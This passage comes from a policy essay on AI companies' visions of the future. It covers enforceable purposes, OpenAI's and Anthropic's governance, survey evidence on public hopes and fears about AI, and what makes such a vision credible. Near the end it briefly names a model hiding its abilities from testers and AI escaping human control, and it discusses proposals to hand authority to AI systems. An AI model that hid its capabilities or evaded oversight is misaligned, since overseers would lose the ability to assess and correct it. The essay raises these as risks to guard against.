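Nielsen sketches his own vision, a "loving plurality of posthumanities" in which humans live alongside many new kinds of mind. He admits that it lacks detail and focuses too much on technology and too little on new forms of social organisation. If someone who has thought this hard about the subject finds his own vision lacking, a legal duty to produce one would probably lead to a lot of padding. Nielsen suggests a prize or a journal for papers that imagine new possibilities, which would at least mean that companies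 weren't the only source of them.

He argues that markets supply safety well when customers bear the risk themselves and can see it. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, sales never recovered and other manufacturers learned to make safer jets. Markets do much worse when the harm is delayed or spread across everyone, as with carbon emissions. A developer who intends a good future but relies on competition to make it safe has therefore not addressed harms of this second kind.

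### Limits, or a good place to decide from

Developers could state limits instead of ends. People who disagree about the best future can often agree on what nobody should do, and a limit is easier to check than a stated vision of the future. Aguirre's proposed ban on AI that combines autonomy, generality and high capability is a limit of this kind. OpenAI has set limits for itself in its Preparedness Framework, under which an internal group assesses the risks of its models. But OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

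Developers need to say what future they intend, as well as accept limits on how they pursue it. A taxi driver who promises to obey the speed limit still hasn't told his passenger where they are going. No one can judge whether a 1% risk of catastrophe is proportionate without knowing what the risk is meant to achieve, so a company that wants the public to accept such a risk has to name a benefit.

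MacAskill offers another middle position in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). He defines a viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like, much as lost hikers can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know which way to go. MacAskill rejects fixed utopias because every generation's ideal society has looked dreadful to later ones. But he thinks solving problems one at a time would also be inadequate, because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once and people would need a way to rank them.

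He builds on Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health. The equivalents for a society might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low levels of catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible, letting better arguments win over time, and making these arrangements hard to overturn. He calls the list provisional.

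A viatopia is a better aim for a company to state than a utopia, because people with different ideals could share it. But it doesn't yet settle whether to speed AI up to cure disease or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, which is the question MacAskill uses against piecemeal reform. He lists both abundance and low risk but doesn't rank them. Keeping options open isn't neutral between people either. A man of 80 with heart failure may have only one option left, a cure that comes soon, and a long period of reflection would rule it out.

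In an online reply to MacAskill, Charbel Raphael proposes combining viatopia with its rivals. Countries and smaller groups would experiment with their own ideals, part of the world's resources would go to urgent problems, and viatopia would provide a shared sense of direction. That last part would be the hardest, because common values usually emerge from history rather than design, though Charbel Raphael cites the UN Charter as a success.

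The objections to stated futures are good reasons not to make companies describe an ideal society. They are much weaker reasons not to make a company state what a particular system is for, whom it is likely to harm, which alternatives were rejected and what would make the company stop. This duty should grow with the damage a project could do and the difficulty of undoing it. Developers of meeting-transcription software need not explain what future they intend, but a company whose own leaders warn of mass unemployment or catastrophe owes that explanation to the people who would suffer them.

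### What a stated purpose binds a company to

A stated purpose is more useful if somebody can enforce it. OpenAI's 2018 charter is a public promise, but a promise on a website isn't normally a contract with its readers, so a member of the public would be unlikely to win a lawsuit against OpenAI for abandoning its pledge to stop competing with a careful rival.

A charity's purpose has more legal force. Willison notes that the US tax authority can use a charity's declared mission to judge whether it should keep its tax exemption. State attorneys general can also require a charity to use its assets for its purpose. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, sued to enforce OpenAI's original purpose, while the company denied ever promising to remain a nonprofit. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found he had sued too late and that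 the judge dismissed his claims. The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, the verdict also left open whether donors can bring such a case.

California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit, but he secured his own conditions when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Under a signed memorandum, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the new for-profit company, in which it holds a 26% stake. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's safety thresholds. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission.

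Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies how nonprofits answer to the public, argues that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when neither organisation's mission mentions it. The memorandum's conditions partly address this because they apply regardless of the mission. His stronger criticism is that the directors were largely overseeing themselves, since all but one sat on both boards when he wrote. He prefers arrangements like the one in 1992, when regulators required Health Net, a Californian nonprofit that was becoming a for-profit insurer, to transfer 80% of its equity to a separate foundation.

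A year after the deal, *OpenAI Report Card* reported that two of the foundation's 11 directors didn't also sit on the company's board. The memorandum had required the foundation to add one such director within a year, and it did so about six weeks early. Critics could check this because the condition specified a number and a date, but they have no comparable way to check whether AGI benefits all of humanity.

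OpenAI's for-profit arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of other people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Under Delaware law, which governs both, the directors decide how to strike that balance. Only shareholders can sue over it, and they normally need at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's May 2026 valuation of $852 billion. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 therefore made it far easier for shareholders to sue over how the company pursues its mission. Winning would still be hard, because the law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve.

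Anthropic also has a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint four of its seven directors. The founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them choose the other three. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that picking the trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He hadn't seen an explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

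Formal powers can also fail in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than a concern about safety, led to the dismissal, so the episode tested the board's power over the chief executive rather than the mission. Lévesque (2026) concludes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all favour money when it conflicts with their missions, despite their different legal forms.

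| Where the purpose or promise appears | Who can enforce it | What they can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary charter | Almost nobody directly | Little beyond the law against misleading claims |
| Charity's mission | Tax authority and state attorneys general | Proper use of the charity's assets, and its tax exemption |
| OpenAI's memorandum | California's attorney general | Specific conditions, such as who appoints directors |
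| Public benefit corporation's purpose | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The directors' duty to balance interests |
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees, but no outsiders | The choice of four directors |
| Factual claims to customers or investors | Attorneys general, regulators and sometimes those misled | Honesty about the facts claimed |

Outsiders may be best able to challenge developers on their factual claims. California sued OpenAI in late 2026 under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public with assurances that it monitored its experimental models and tested them in secure environments. The state could prove this without having to prove anything about whether the company's work benefits humanity.

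A developer that describes its plans precisely takes on a legal risk that a rival can avoid by promising only to do good, which gives companies a reason to stay vague. A duty to state a purpose would work better if it required the same detail from every developer, as clinical trial registries do when they make researchers name the primary outcome in advance.

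## What do people hope for and fear?

A company could state its purpose exactly and keep to it, yet still build something few people want. Pollsters, universities and AI companies have questioned more than 200,000 people about AI, so there is a good deal of evidence about what people want. In a very large American survey, the most popular hope was that AI would cure diseases, and the most common fear was that it would take jobs. Developers promise cures, but several also measure their success by whether a machine can do most jobs.

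### Hopes for cures, fears for jobs

Anthropic (2026) commissioned that survey, the Anthropic Public Record, from the polling company YouGov. In November and December 2025, YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States. People chose their three main hopes for AI from a list of 17. Of those surveyed, 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's, and 36% chose helping people with disabilities. Technological progress and an easier life in general tied at 23%. Therapy and relief from loneliness were among the least popular choices.

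YouGov also showed people a list of 20 possible harms. They marked each one that concerned them and rated how worried they were, and Anthropic counted everyone who was at least somewhat worried. By that measure, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about cognitive dependency (people relying on AI so much that they can no longer think for themselves), and 52% about misinformation. No other harm worried a majority. People were more concerned about criminals, terrorists and surveillance than about AI "going rogue".

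Anthropic warns that the 48% of Americans who put cures among their top three hopes can't be compared with the 64% who worry about job loss. Respondents could pick only three of 17 hopes, so even if everyone liked all 17, the average hope could be picked by only 3/17 of people, or about 18%. They could report as many of the 20 fears as they had, so every fear could have reached 100%. The 48% for cures is nearly three times the average for hopes, and it probably understates how many people would be glad of a cure. The 64% for job loss includes people who are only somewhat worried.

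Jobs were the top worry in every state, held by 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans. The share was nearly ten percentage points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or less.

The fear of becoming dependent on AI seems to be mostly about the future or about other people. Only about one in five of those who worry about dependency would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about one in three of those who don't worry.

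Many people also don't want AI to do things they think it can do well. Three-quarters thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, yet nearly half didn't want AI involved at all in research or data analysis in their own work. People accepted AI more readily for tasks they thought it did well, so some of this reluctance may fade as AI improves.

Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about developing and using AI, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. The federal government got 20% and independent experts 43%. When YouGov asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity, people most often chose holding companies legally liable for harm (47%) and putting safety before growth (44%). While 27% chose slowing development for safety, people could pick only three answers, so more might accept a slower pace.

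### Interviews with 80,508 users

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* used open-ended interviews, so people weren't limited to a pollster's list of answers. The company invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of Claude. During one week in December 2025, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, followed up on their answers, and later sorted each person's main hope into one of nine kinds.

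| Main hope | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Doing their job better, with AI handling routine tasks | 18.8% |
| Personal growth, health or emotional support | 13.7% |
| Organising daily life | 13.5% |
| More free time | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Solving society's problems, such as disease and poverty | 9.4% |
| Building a business | 8.7% |
| Learning | 8.4% |
| Creative work | 5.6% |

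Follow-up questions often changed people's answers. Some people first asked for help with emails but turned out to want more time with their families. One office worker in Colombia was pleased that AI had left them free to cook with their mother on a Tuesday.

Cures were the top hope in the Public Record, but only 9.4% of Claude users put the category that includes them first. Claude users differ from the general public, but the difference in questions probably explains much of the gap. People who are asked what AI could do for them think of their daily lives, while people who see a cure for cancer on a list tend to pick it. Both answers can be sincere, and a company could quote whichever suited its plans.

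People raised 2.3 concerns on average. The most common, raised by 27%, was unreliability, such as invented facts. Jobs and the economy came next at 22%, tied with the loss of human autonomy. Only 7% mentioned existential risk, while 12% complained that AI was too restricted. Concern about jobs and the economy was the best predictor of a person's overall attitude to AI.

Anthropic's main finding is that the same person often feels both hope and alarm. A lawyer in Israel, for example, saved time by using AI to review contracts but feared losing the ability to read them unaided. Anthropic paired five benefits with harms that might come with them, such as learning from AI with losing the habit of thinking. The link was strongest for emotional support, where people who valued it were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it.

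The correlation between hoping for economic gains and fearing economic losses was 0.16, the weakest of the five pairs, which averaged 0.25. (A correlation of 0 would mean no link, and 1 a perfect one.) Even 0.25 is modest, so not everyone is torn between hope and fear. On jobs, the hopeful and the fearful are often different people. Among entrepreneurs and other independent workers, 47% said they had already gained economically from AI, compared with 14% of people employed by institutions.

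The interview may have produced some of this ambivalence, because Claude first asked about people's hopes and then about how AI might develop in ways that went against them. Anthropic replies that this would have affected all five pairs about equally, whereas the strength of the link varied a good deal. That is a fair reason to think the format doesn't explain all of the ambivalence, but it may still explain some of it.

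### What the builders expect

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do but had very different expectations for its future. On average, US workers thought AI would be able to do the work that fills 28% of their working hours by 2030, while the staff thought 75%. Experience may explain part of the gap. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of the staff say AI cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work.

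Among both the public and the staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Adopting the staff's forecasts might therefore not reassure Americans, who might well come to expect more unemployment than they do now, though they would also have reason to expect more wealth. When the researchers ran each person's answers through Anthropic's economic model, the median growth rate for 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff.

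Experts outside Anthropic are more hopeful than the public too. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024, along with 1,013 experts who had written for or spoken at AI conferences, for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares their answers about the next 20 years. It reports that 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, while 69% and 21% expected a positive effect on the economy. But 39% of experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs and only 19% expected more, compared with 64% and 5% of the public. Pew also reports that both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried about lax government oversight.

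Medical care had one of the largest gaps, with 84% of experts but 44% of the public expecting a positive effect, even though cures are what Americans most want from AI. The answers are two years old, and medical care covers much more than cures. Still, the answers suggest that developers haven't yet convinced the public of their best argument.

A more recent poll suggests that Americans are more optimistic about AI's effect on economic growth than about its effect on jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an online poll of over 7,300 adults, conducted in October 2026. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 percentage points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by 30 points on whether it would create more jobs. Growth was the only one of six topics on which positive answers led. The other topics included quality of life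 and support for developing AI at all.

### Differences between countries

Americans are gloomier about AI than most of the world. In spring 2025, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries, as reported by Stanford HAI. Overall, 59% thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, but 52% said such products made them nervous. People in China and Southeast Asia were among the most optimistic, and those in North America and Europe among the least. In the United States, 33% thought AI would make their own job better, compared with 40% worldwide. Optimism can also fade, as in India, where the share of people who were nervous rose by 14 points in a year.

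What people want from AI also depends on what they lack. In Anthropic's interviews, users in Africa, South Asia and Latin America were especially likely to want help starting a business, often because they couldn't raise money or hire staff. Learning was the main hope of 13% of people in South Asia and 14% in Central Asia, compared with 8% overall, and many mentioned a shortage of teachers or the cost of tutors. North Americans were more likely to want help managing their lives. East Asians worried less than others about governance and surveillance, but more about losing their ability to think and their sense of meaning.

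In North America, 25% of users raised jobs and the economy as a concern, compared with 18% in sub-Saharan Africa. Anthropic suggests that displacement may feel abstract where AI hasn't yet visibly entered daily work. But in a University of Melbourne survey of 47 countries, over 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of North America and Europe. The survey was online and over-represented educated city dwellers in Nigeria, so it casts doubt on Anthropic's explanation but doesn't disprove it. A more important reason for the difference may be that some people, such as an entrepreneur in Lagos with no staff, have no employees for AI to replace.

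Trust in governments varies even more. 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, while 81% of Singaporeans trusted theirs. Across 25 countries surveyed by Pew, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. This is a problem for any treaty that would start with the United States and China in charge, because much of the world trusts neither to regulate AI effectively.

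### How far to trust the answers

Anthropic, which sells AI, ran or commissioned three of these studies. But it published the unflattering figure of 15% for trust in AI companies, and independent researchers have found at least as much anxiety about jobs. In *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 83% of US adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates.

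The interviews are weaker evidence of what humanity thinks than their size suggests, because all 80,508 participants already used Claude and agreed to talk to it. Interviewing more users wouldn't show what non-users think. About 67% of participants had a positive view of AI, but people who dislike chatbots were presumably less likely to accept an invitation to chat with one.

The way a question is asked can greatly change the result. About 22% of Claude's interviewees raised jobs or the economy unprompted, 64% of Americans given a list marked job loss as a worry, and 83% expected a net loss of jobs when Elon University asked. But many people apparently expect AI to take somebody else's job, since only 11% in the Ipsos survey thought AI was very likely to replace their own within five years, and 56% thought it wasn't likely.

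Elon University also asked people whether they agreed with various statements, but people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. For example, 60% agreed that workers must adapt by themselves rather than expect outside help, and 59% agreed that the wealth from AI should be widely shared. A person can hold both views, but agreeing with one doesn't reliably predict how that person would vote on a tax.

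The greatest difficulty is that people can hope for what AI could do without wanting human-level AI. Someone who picked a cure for Alzheimer's from YouGov's list didn't say whether it should come from a specialised drug-discovery tool or a machine that can do every job in the laboratory. A developer who cites the 48% as support for building human-level AI therefore claims too much, particularly since few Americans wanted fast development when pollsters described expert-level and superhuman systems to them.

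Other answers suggest that people like AI for particular tasks. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, described Americans as fairly receptive to AI that develops medicines, forecasts the weather or detects fraud. About 70% accepted its use in searching for financial crimes. But 60% wanted it to play no role in decisions about governing the country, and 73% wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith in God. This pattern fits the tools that Aguirre would allow better than it fits a machine that does everything, though people might also accept a general system if it weren't used for government or religious advice.

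### What developers promise and what people ask for

The table compares the main promises with the closest survey answers. The percentages come from different questions, so they show the general direction of opinion but not which promise is most popular.

| What developers promise | What people say | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Cures for disease | 48% of Americans put this in their top three hopes | Close |
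| Faster technological progress | 23% put this in their top three | Partial |
| Abundance | More Americans expect faster growth than don't, and 59% want AI's wealth widely shared | Depends on who gets the wealth |
| Machines that do most human work | 64% worry about job loss | Poor |
| A personal AI for everyone | About three-quarters would let AI help with daily tasks, but few hope it will relieve loneliness | Good for chores, poor for company |
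| Protection from other dangers | People worry about misinformation and crime that AI itself could make worse | Partial |
| Successors to humanity | None of the nine kinds of hope resembles this, and 22% of users fear a loss of human autonomy | Poor |

Fighting disease is the goal that developers and the public agree on most. It is also the goal that narrower tools are most likely to achieve, so it may be one of the weaker reasons to build human-level AI in particular, even though it has the most public support.

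People disagree most about work. An engineer may see success in OpenAI's definition of AGI, while an accountant may see the loss of her job. Developers know about this conflict. Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) pairs the most popular prediction about AI with the most common fear.

People want machines to take over some of their work. The largest group of Claude users wanted to hand over routine tasks so that they could concentrate on harder or more satisfying ones, and others wanted to leave the office in time to collect their children. They imagined keeping their jobs and their pay while doing less of the tedious part. One healthcare worker, who received 100 to 150 text messages a day from doctors and nurses, said AI had lifted the pressure of documentation and left more patience for the nurses. If AI did the rest of the job as well,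 that worker would have more time but would no longer be caring for patients.

A developer could reply that people fear losing their jobs mainly because they need the wages, and that a generous basic income would remove the fear. This may be partly right, since asking people about job loss doesn't show what they would choose if their rent were secure. But Elon University found that 70% of workers considered paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose, and 81% to their role in their family. A government payment might replace a father's salary without replacing his feeling that he supports his children, so a promise of abundance would have to address both.

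### What has happened to jobs so far

The fear of job loss has some basis, though the evidence is still thin. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) cites the company's earlier research, which found tentative signs that US employers had slowed hiring of recent graduates and other early-career workers. AI is only one possible cause. Employers may also have become cautious about hiring beginners because many companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates had then risen sharply.

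*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring while its use of AI agents grew rapidly. By August, agents working interactively with staff worked six hours for every hour employees did. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so managers increasingly looked for independence and good judgement. Anthropic is unusual, and a smaller share of junior hires doesn't necessarily mean fewer of them. But if other companies hire the same way, a 22-year-old may struggle to get the first job in which people usually acquire that judgement.

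A shortage of new jobs is harder to see than a wave of layoffs, because companies don't announce the jobs they decide not to advertise. Polls, however, can make job losses look more common than they are. Berkowitz mentions an August survey in which more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had, but if one person in a group of twenty friends loses a job, all twenty can answer yes.

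### What weight hopes and fears should have

People's fears are sometimes good evidence about their own work. Anthropic found that Claude users in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI were three times as likely to mention a threat to their job as those in the least exposed quarter. Early-career workers were more worried than senior ones, which fits the evidence on hiring. These figures are rough because Claude inferred people's occupations and worries from what they mentioned, but software engineers' fears do seem to have some basis. The public has no similar firsthand knowledge for forecasting whether AI will cure cancer or escape human control.

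Other answers express what people value, and here the public doesn't need expertise. Yam quotes a schoolteacher who wants adults to pass on curiosity and problem-solving to children, so that the children don't leave the struggle of learning to a machine. A developer might show that pupils with an AI tutor get better marks, but that wouldn't answer a teacher who thinks the struggle is valuable in itself. Such preferences deserve respect even when they are inconvenient, though they don't automatically outweigh everyone else's. A man with Parkinson's disease, for example, may care more about a cure than about how children learn.

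Pew's records don't offer much support for the view, held by some people in the industry, that public anxiety about AI will pass because people always distrust new technology. People do get used to things, but in 1999, when about 40% of Americans used the internet, 62% already liked having access to so much information, and Yam recalls no comparable anxiety about what it would do to society. She adds that people chose to go online, whereas they may not know when they are dealing with AI.

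It is also unclear whether familiarity with AI reassures people. In the Public Record, 54% of those who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used it, but early adopters may have been more optimistic to begin with. In Elon University's survey, 80% of people who had used a chatbot in the past week expected a net loss of jobs, almost the same as the 83% of all adults. Among Claude users whose work had sped up, those with the biggest gains were the most worried. A translator who finishes a week's work in a morning, for example, can see that her client may soon need less of her time.

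Pollsters could measure how much people's views change as they learn about AI by surveying the same people over several years, or by giving a random half of respondents good evidence about what AI can do and comparing the two halves' answers. They could also ask about specific trade-offs instead of asking whether people hope AI will cure Alzheimer's. For example, they could ask a woman whose mother has the disease whether she would rather have a treatment in twelve years from specialised tools, or one in eight years from a machine that could also do her job and carried some risk of catastrophe.

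## What would make a vision of the future credible?

A woman choosing between those two treatments would also have to decide whether to believe the people offering them. Few Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about the technology, and people in and around the industry disagree about why. Some think industry leaders have talked too much about danger. Others think companies have delivered too little, or that the public sees the industry as working against them.

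### Why people doubt the promises

In *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng blames distrust of AI on hype about its dangers, much of it from leading AI companies that wanted their technology to seem extraordinarily powerful. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, thinks Amodei adds to the distrust whenever he presents Anthropic as the safe AI company, because he implies that AI is unsafe. Airlines learned to avoid this, and by the 1930s their advertisements left out mountains, night flights and large bodies of water because these might make people think of crashes. Pan Am ran a campaign in the 1980s to reassure passengers about its security, and in 1988 a bomb brought down one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

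Airlines stopped advertising safety, but inspectors went on checking the aircraft, and passengers probably relaxed because crashes became rare. An AI company that kept quiet about a danger it believed in would be deceiving its customers. Talk of catastrophe also explains little of what people say they fear, since more Americans worry about jobs than about AI escaping control. But executives have warned about jobs too, so Ng and Gioino may be partly right.

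Amodei rejects their explanation. In an August 2026 post on X, quoted by Willison (2026), he called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that goes back decades. He wrote that ordinary people always suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of looking for new ways to cheat them. He expected a cheerful marketing campaign to fail, because most people now consider it deceptive to say that AI will cure cancer, but he thought "actually curing cancer" would work. He considered the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, to be that they haven't yet kept their big promises. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also vowed to make no empty promises before there were real accomplishments. Yet he made a small promise in the same post by mentioning "early glimmers" of what could be incredible results in biology.

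In July, J.B. Branch, who works on AI policy at the consumer group Public Citizen, had offered a different explanation, that distrust is a reasonable response to how technology companies make money. They trained AI on books, journalism and music without permission and told people their jobs were at risk, and he argues that the profits go to billionaires while communities bear the costs. He dismisses the companies' new training academies and fellowships as public relations. Even Ng, who is much friendlier to the industry, observes that many people take "higher productivity" to mean their boss will make more money.

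If Branch is right, curing cancer would help less than Amodei hopes. The discoverers of insulin sold their patent for a token sum in 1923 so that the drug would be widely available. About a century later, some Americans had no doubt that insulin worked but were rationing their doses because of the price. Results would probably persuade more people than advertisements, but a cure would show only that a company can make medicines. People would still want to know what the company meant to do with their jobs.

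### Being trusted and deserving it

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should trust those who are trustworthy and distrust those who aren't. She therefore objects to treating more trust as the goal, and thinks a company that asks how to win back trust is asking the wrong question. She judges trustworthiness by honesty, competence and reliability at a particular task. For example, a parent might trust a teacher to teach reading but not to drive the school bus.

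Amodei's talk of keeping promises is about competence and reliability, while Ng's complaint about hype is about honesty. Branch's complaint doesn't fit any of the three very well. A company can be honest, competent and reliable in serving its shareholders, so people also need to know whose interests it serves.

O'Neill says that people who want to be trusted should offer evidence that others can check. They should also make themselves vulnerable, as a shop does when it promises to take back whatever a customer doesn't like. People who present a vision of the future can do this by including commitments that outsiders could catch them breaking.

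Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest what some of those commitments should cover. To try to avoid assuming any particular politics, they ask how the approach of superintelligence should change a person's priorities, whatever those priorities are now. For example, someone who cares only a little about redistribution should still favour more of it once it costs almost nothing. Their criteria are therefore useful for judging visions that start from very different values.

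### Who benefits, and what they live on in the meantime

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would bear her share of the risk from superintelligence, so fairness requires that she also get a share of the benefits. Since nobody could compensate her after a catastrophe, they conclude that everyone exposed to the danger should gain if things go well.

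A vision should therefore explain how the benefits would reach her. If the promise is a cure, somebody has to pay for it and get it to a clinic near her village, and the obligation to do so has to remain in force if the company changes owners. Without such a mechanism, benefits promised to "all of humanity" can easily end up reaching only the company's customers.

The timing of the promise matters too. Bostrom and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows who will create advanced AI, or where. Most people would rather have a secure share of the wealth than a small chance of a fortune, so it makes sense to agree on sharing now, much as people buy insurance before they know whose house will burn down. A company that decides how much to share only after it has created advanced AI first will have much less reason to be generous.

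They also calculate that giving everyone on Earth $40,000 a year with 5% of world output would require an economy 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017. Split equally, 5% of the 2017 economy would have given each person only about $530 a year. At 10% annual growth, reaching the required size would take more than 40 years, so a translator who lost her work at 45 would be over 85 by then.

A credible vision has to describe the transition as well as the destination, because the transition can ruin people. Bostrom and colleagues include continuity among their criteria, meaning that the transition shouldn't concentrate or reshuffle wealth and power more than necessary. For the translator, that could mean payments that begin automatically when employment in her occupation falls by a stated amount, funded by a specified tax. A company can't enact that tax, but it can say which tax it would support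 and how much it would expect to pay. It should also say what would replace the things people value about work besides wages.

### What people will still decide

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how much control people should give up to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view use self-driving cars as an example, arguing that once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers, insisting on human drivers leads to more deaths.

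Rival executives objected without naming Anthropic. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes even if another arrangement would be more efficient. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies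 wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. In February, for instance, he had told an interviewer that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. But he has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Microsoft's Suleyman agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). The complaint has some force, since all these companies are automating increasingly complex work, but it also means Anthropic needs to offer more than a good distinction.

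The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful but hard to apply. A program that matches donated livers to patients is completing a task, but deciding whether the sickest or the youngest patients go first is closer to governing. If the program learns its priorities from past cases, it may set that order without anyone having chosen it. In 2024 Amodei suggested that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they judged worth rewarding in people. That would be governing in the ordinary sense, although he offered it only as a possibility and said the rules might derive from human values.

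A credible vision would list the decisions that people will keep, including some that machines would make better, and say who can overrule the machines on the rest. Otherwise people might hand over one decision after another, each for a good reason, and absent-mindedly lose democracy, as Lazar and Pascal fear.

Formal control over decisions isn't enough if nobody understands them. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. A minister who signs whatever a model recommends because nobody in the department can follow its reasoning is in charge in name only. Experts in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays* call for meaningful ways to appeal to a human. Such an appeal would help a patient who was refused a liver transplant if the human had the time and knowledge to disagree with the machine.

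### Who holds power, and how to remove them

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) warned that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate power and decision-making in an engineering elite. Amodei accepts part of this. According to Ma, he thinks AI tends to concentrate power because models improve with the resources spent on building them. He wants rules that constrain the leading companies, and a supervisory body like FINRA, which polices US stockbrokers under government oversight.

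Bostrom and colleagues explain why removing a ruler could become harder than it has been. A ruler normally depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. With automated security and surveillance, a regime could survive without support from the public or even other elites, and it might hold elections and ignore the results.

A vision should therefore include a way for people to remove leaders who refuse to step down. For an AI company, that means specifying who controls the data centres and the model, and whether they would obey a court or the chief executive. The OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 shows why giving a board this power on paper isn't enough.

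This requirement conflicts with another of Bostrom and colleagues' criteria. They want governments to be able to act quickly, and somebody to be able to stabilise the world if it would otherwise face catastrophe, perhaps through intensive global surveillance or a single world authority. Such powers might save everyone from a cheap doomsday weapon, but they are also the powers a tyrant would want most. The Roman Republic handled emergencies by appointing a dictator for at most six months. This worked for centuries, but in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Anyone whose vision relies on emergency powers should say when those powers expire and who could enforce the deadline.

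### Risks, dates and reasons to stop

So that people can judge the risk, a developer should publish its estimate of the chance of catastrophe, explain who made it, and say what level it would consider too high. It should also name the evidence that would make it stop training, such as a model hiding its abilities from testers. A promise to "proceed responsibly" rules out almost nothing, because it doesn't specify any event that would lead the developer to stop.

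Amodei said in November that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to limit job disruption, or to keep AI from developing more powerful systems by itself. That is more than many executives have offered, but he said only that it "may" make sense, so the company is still free to decide. He could turn it into a commitment by naming a threshold, such as a rise of three percentage points in unemployment within a year, and the products Anthropic would withdraw if it were reached.

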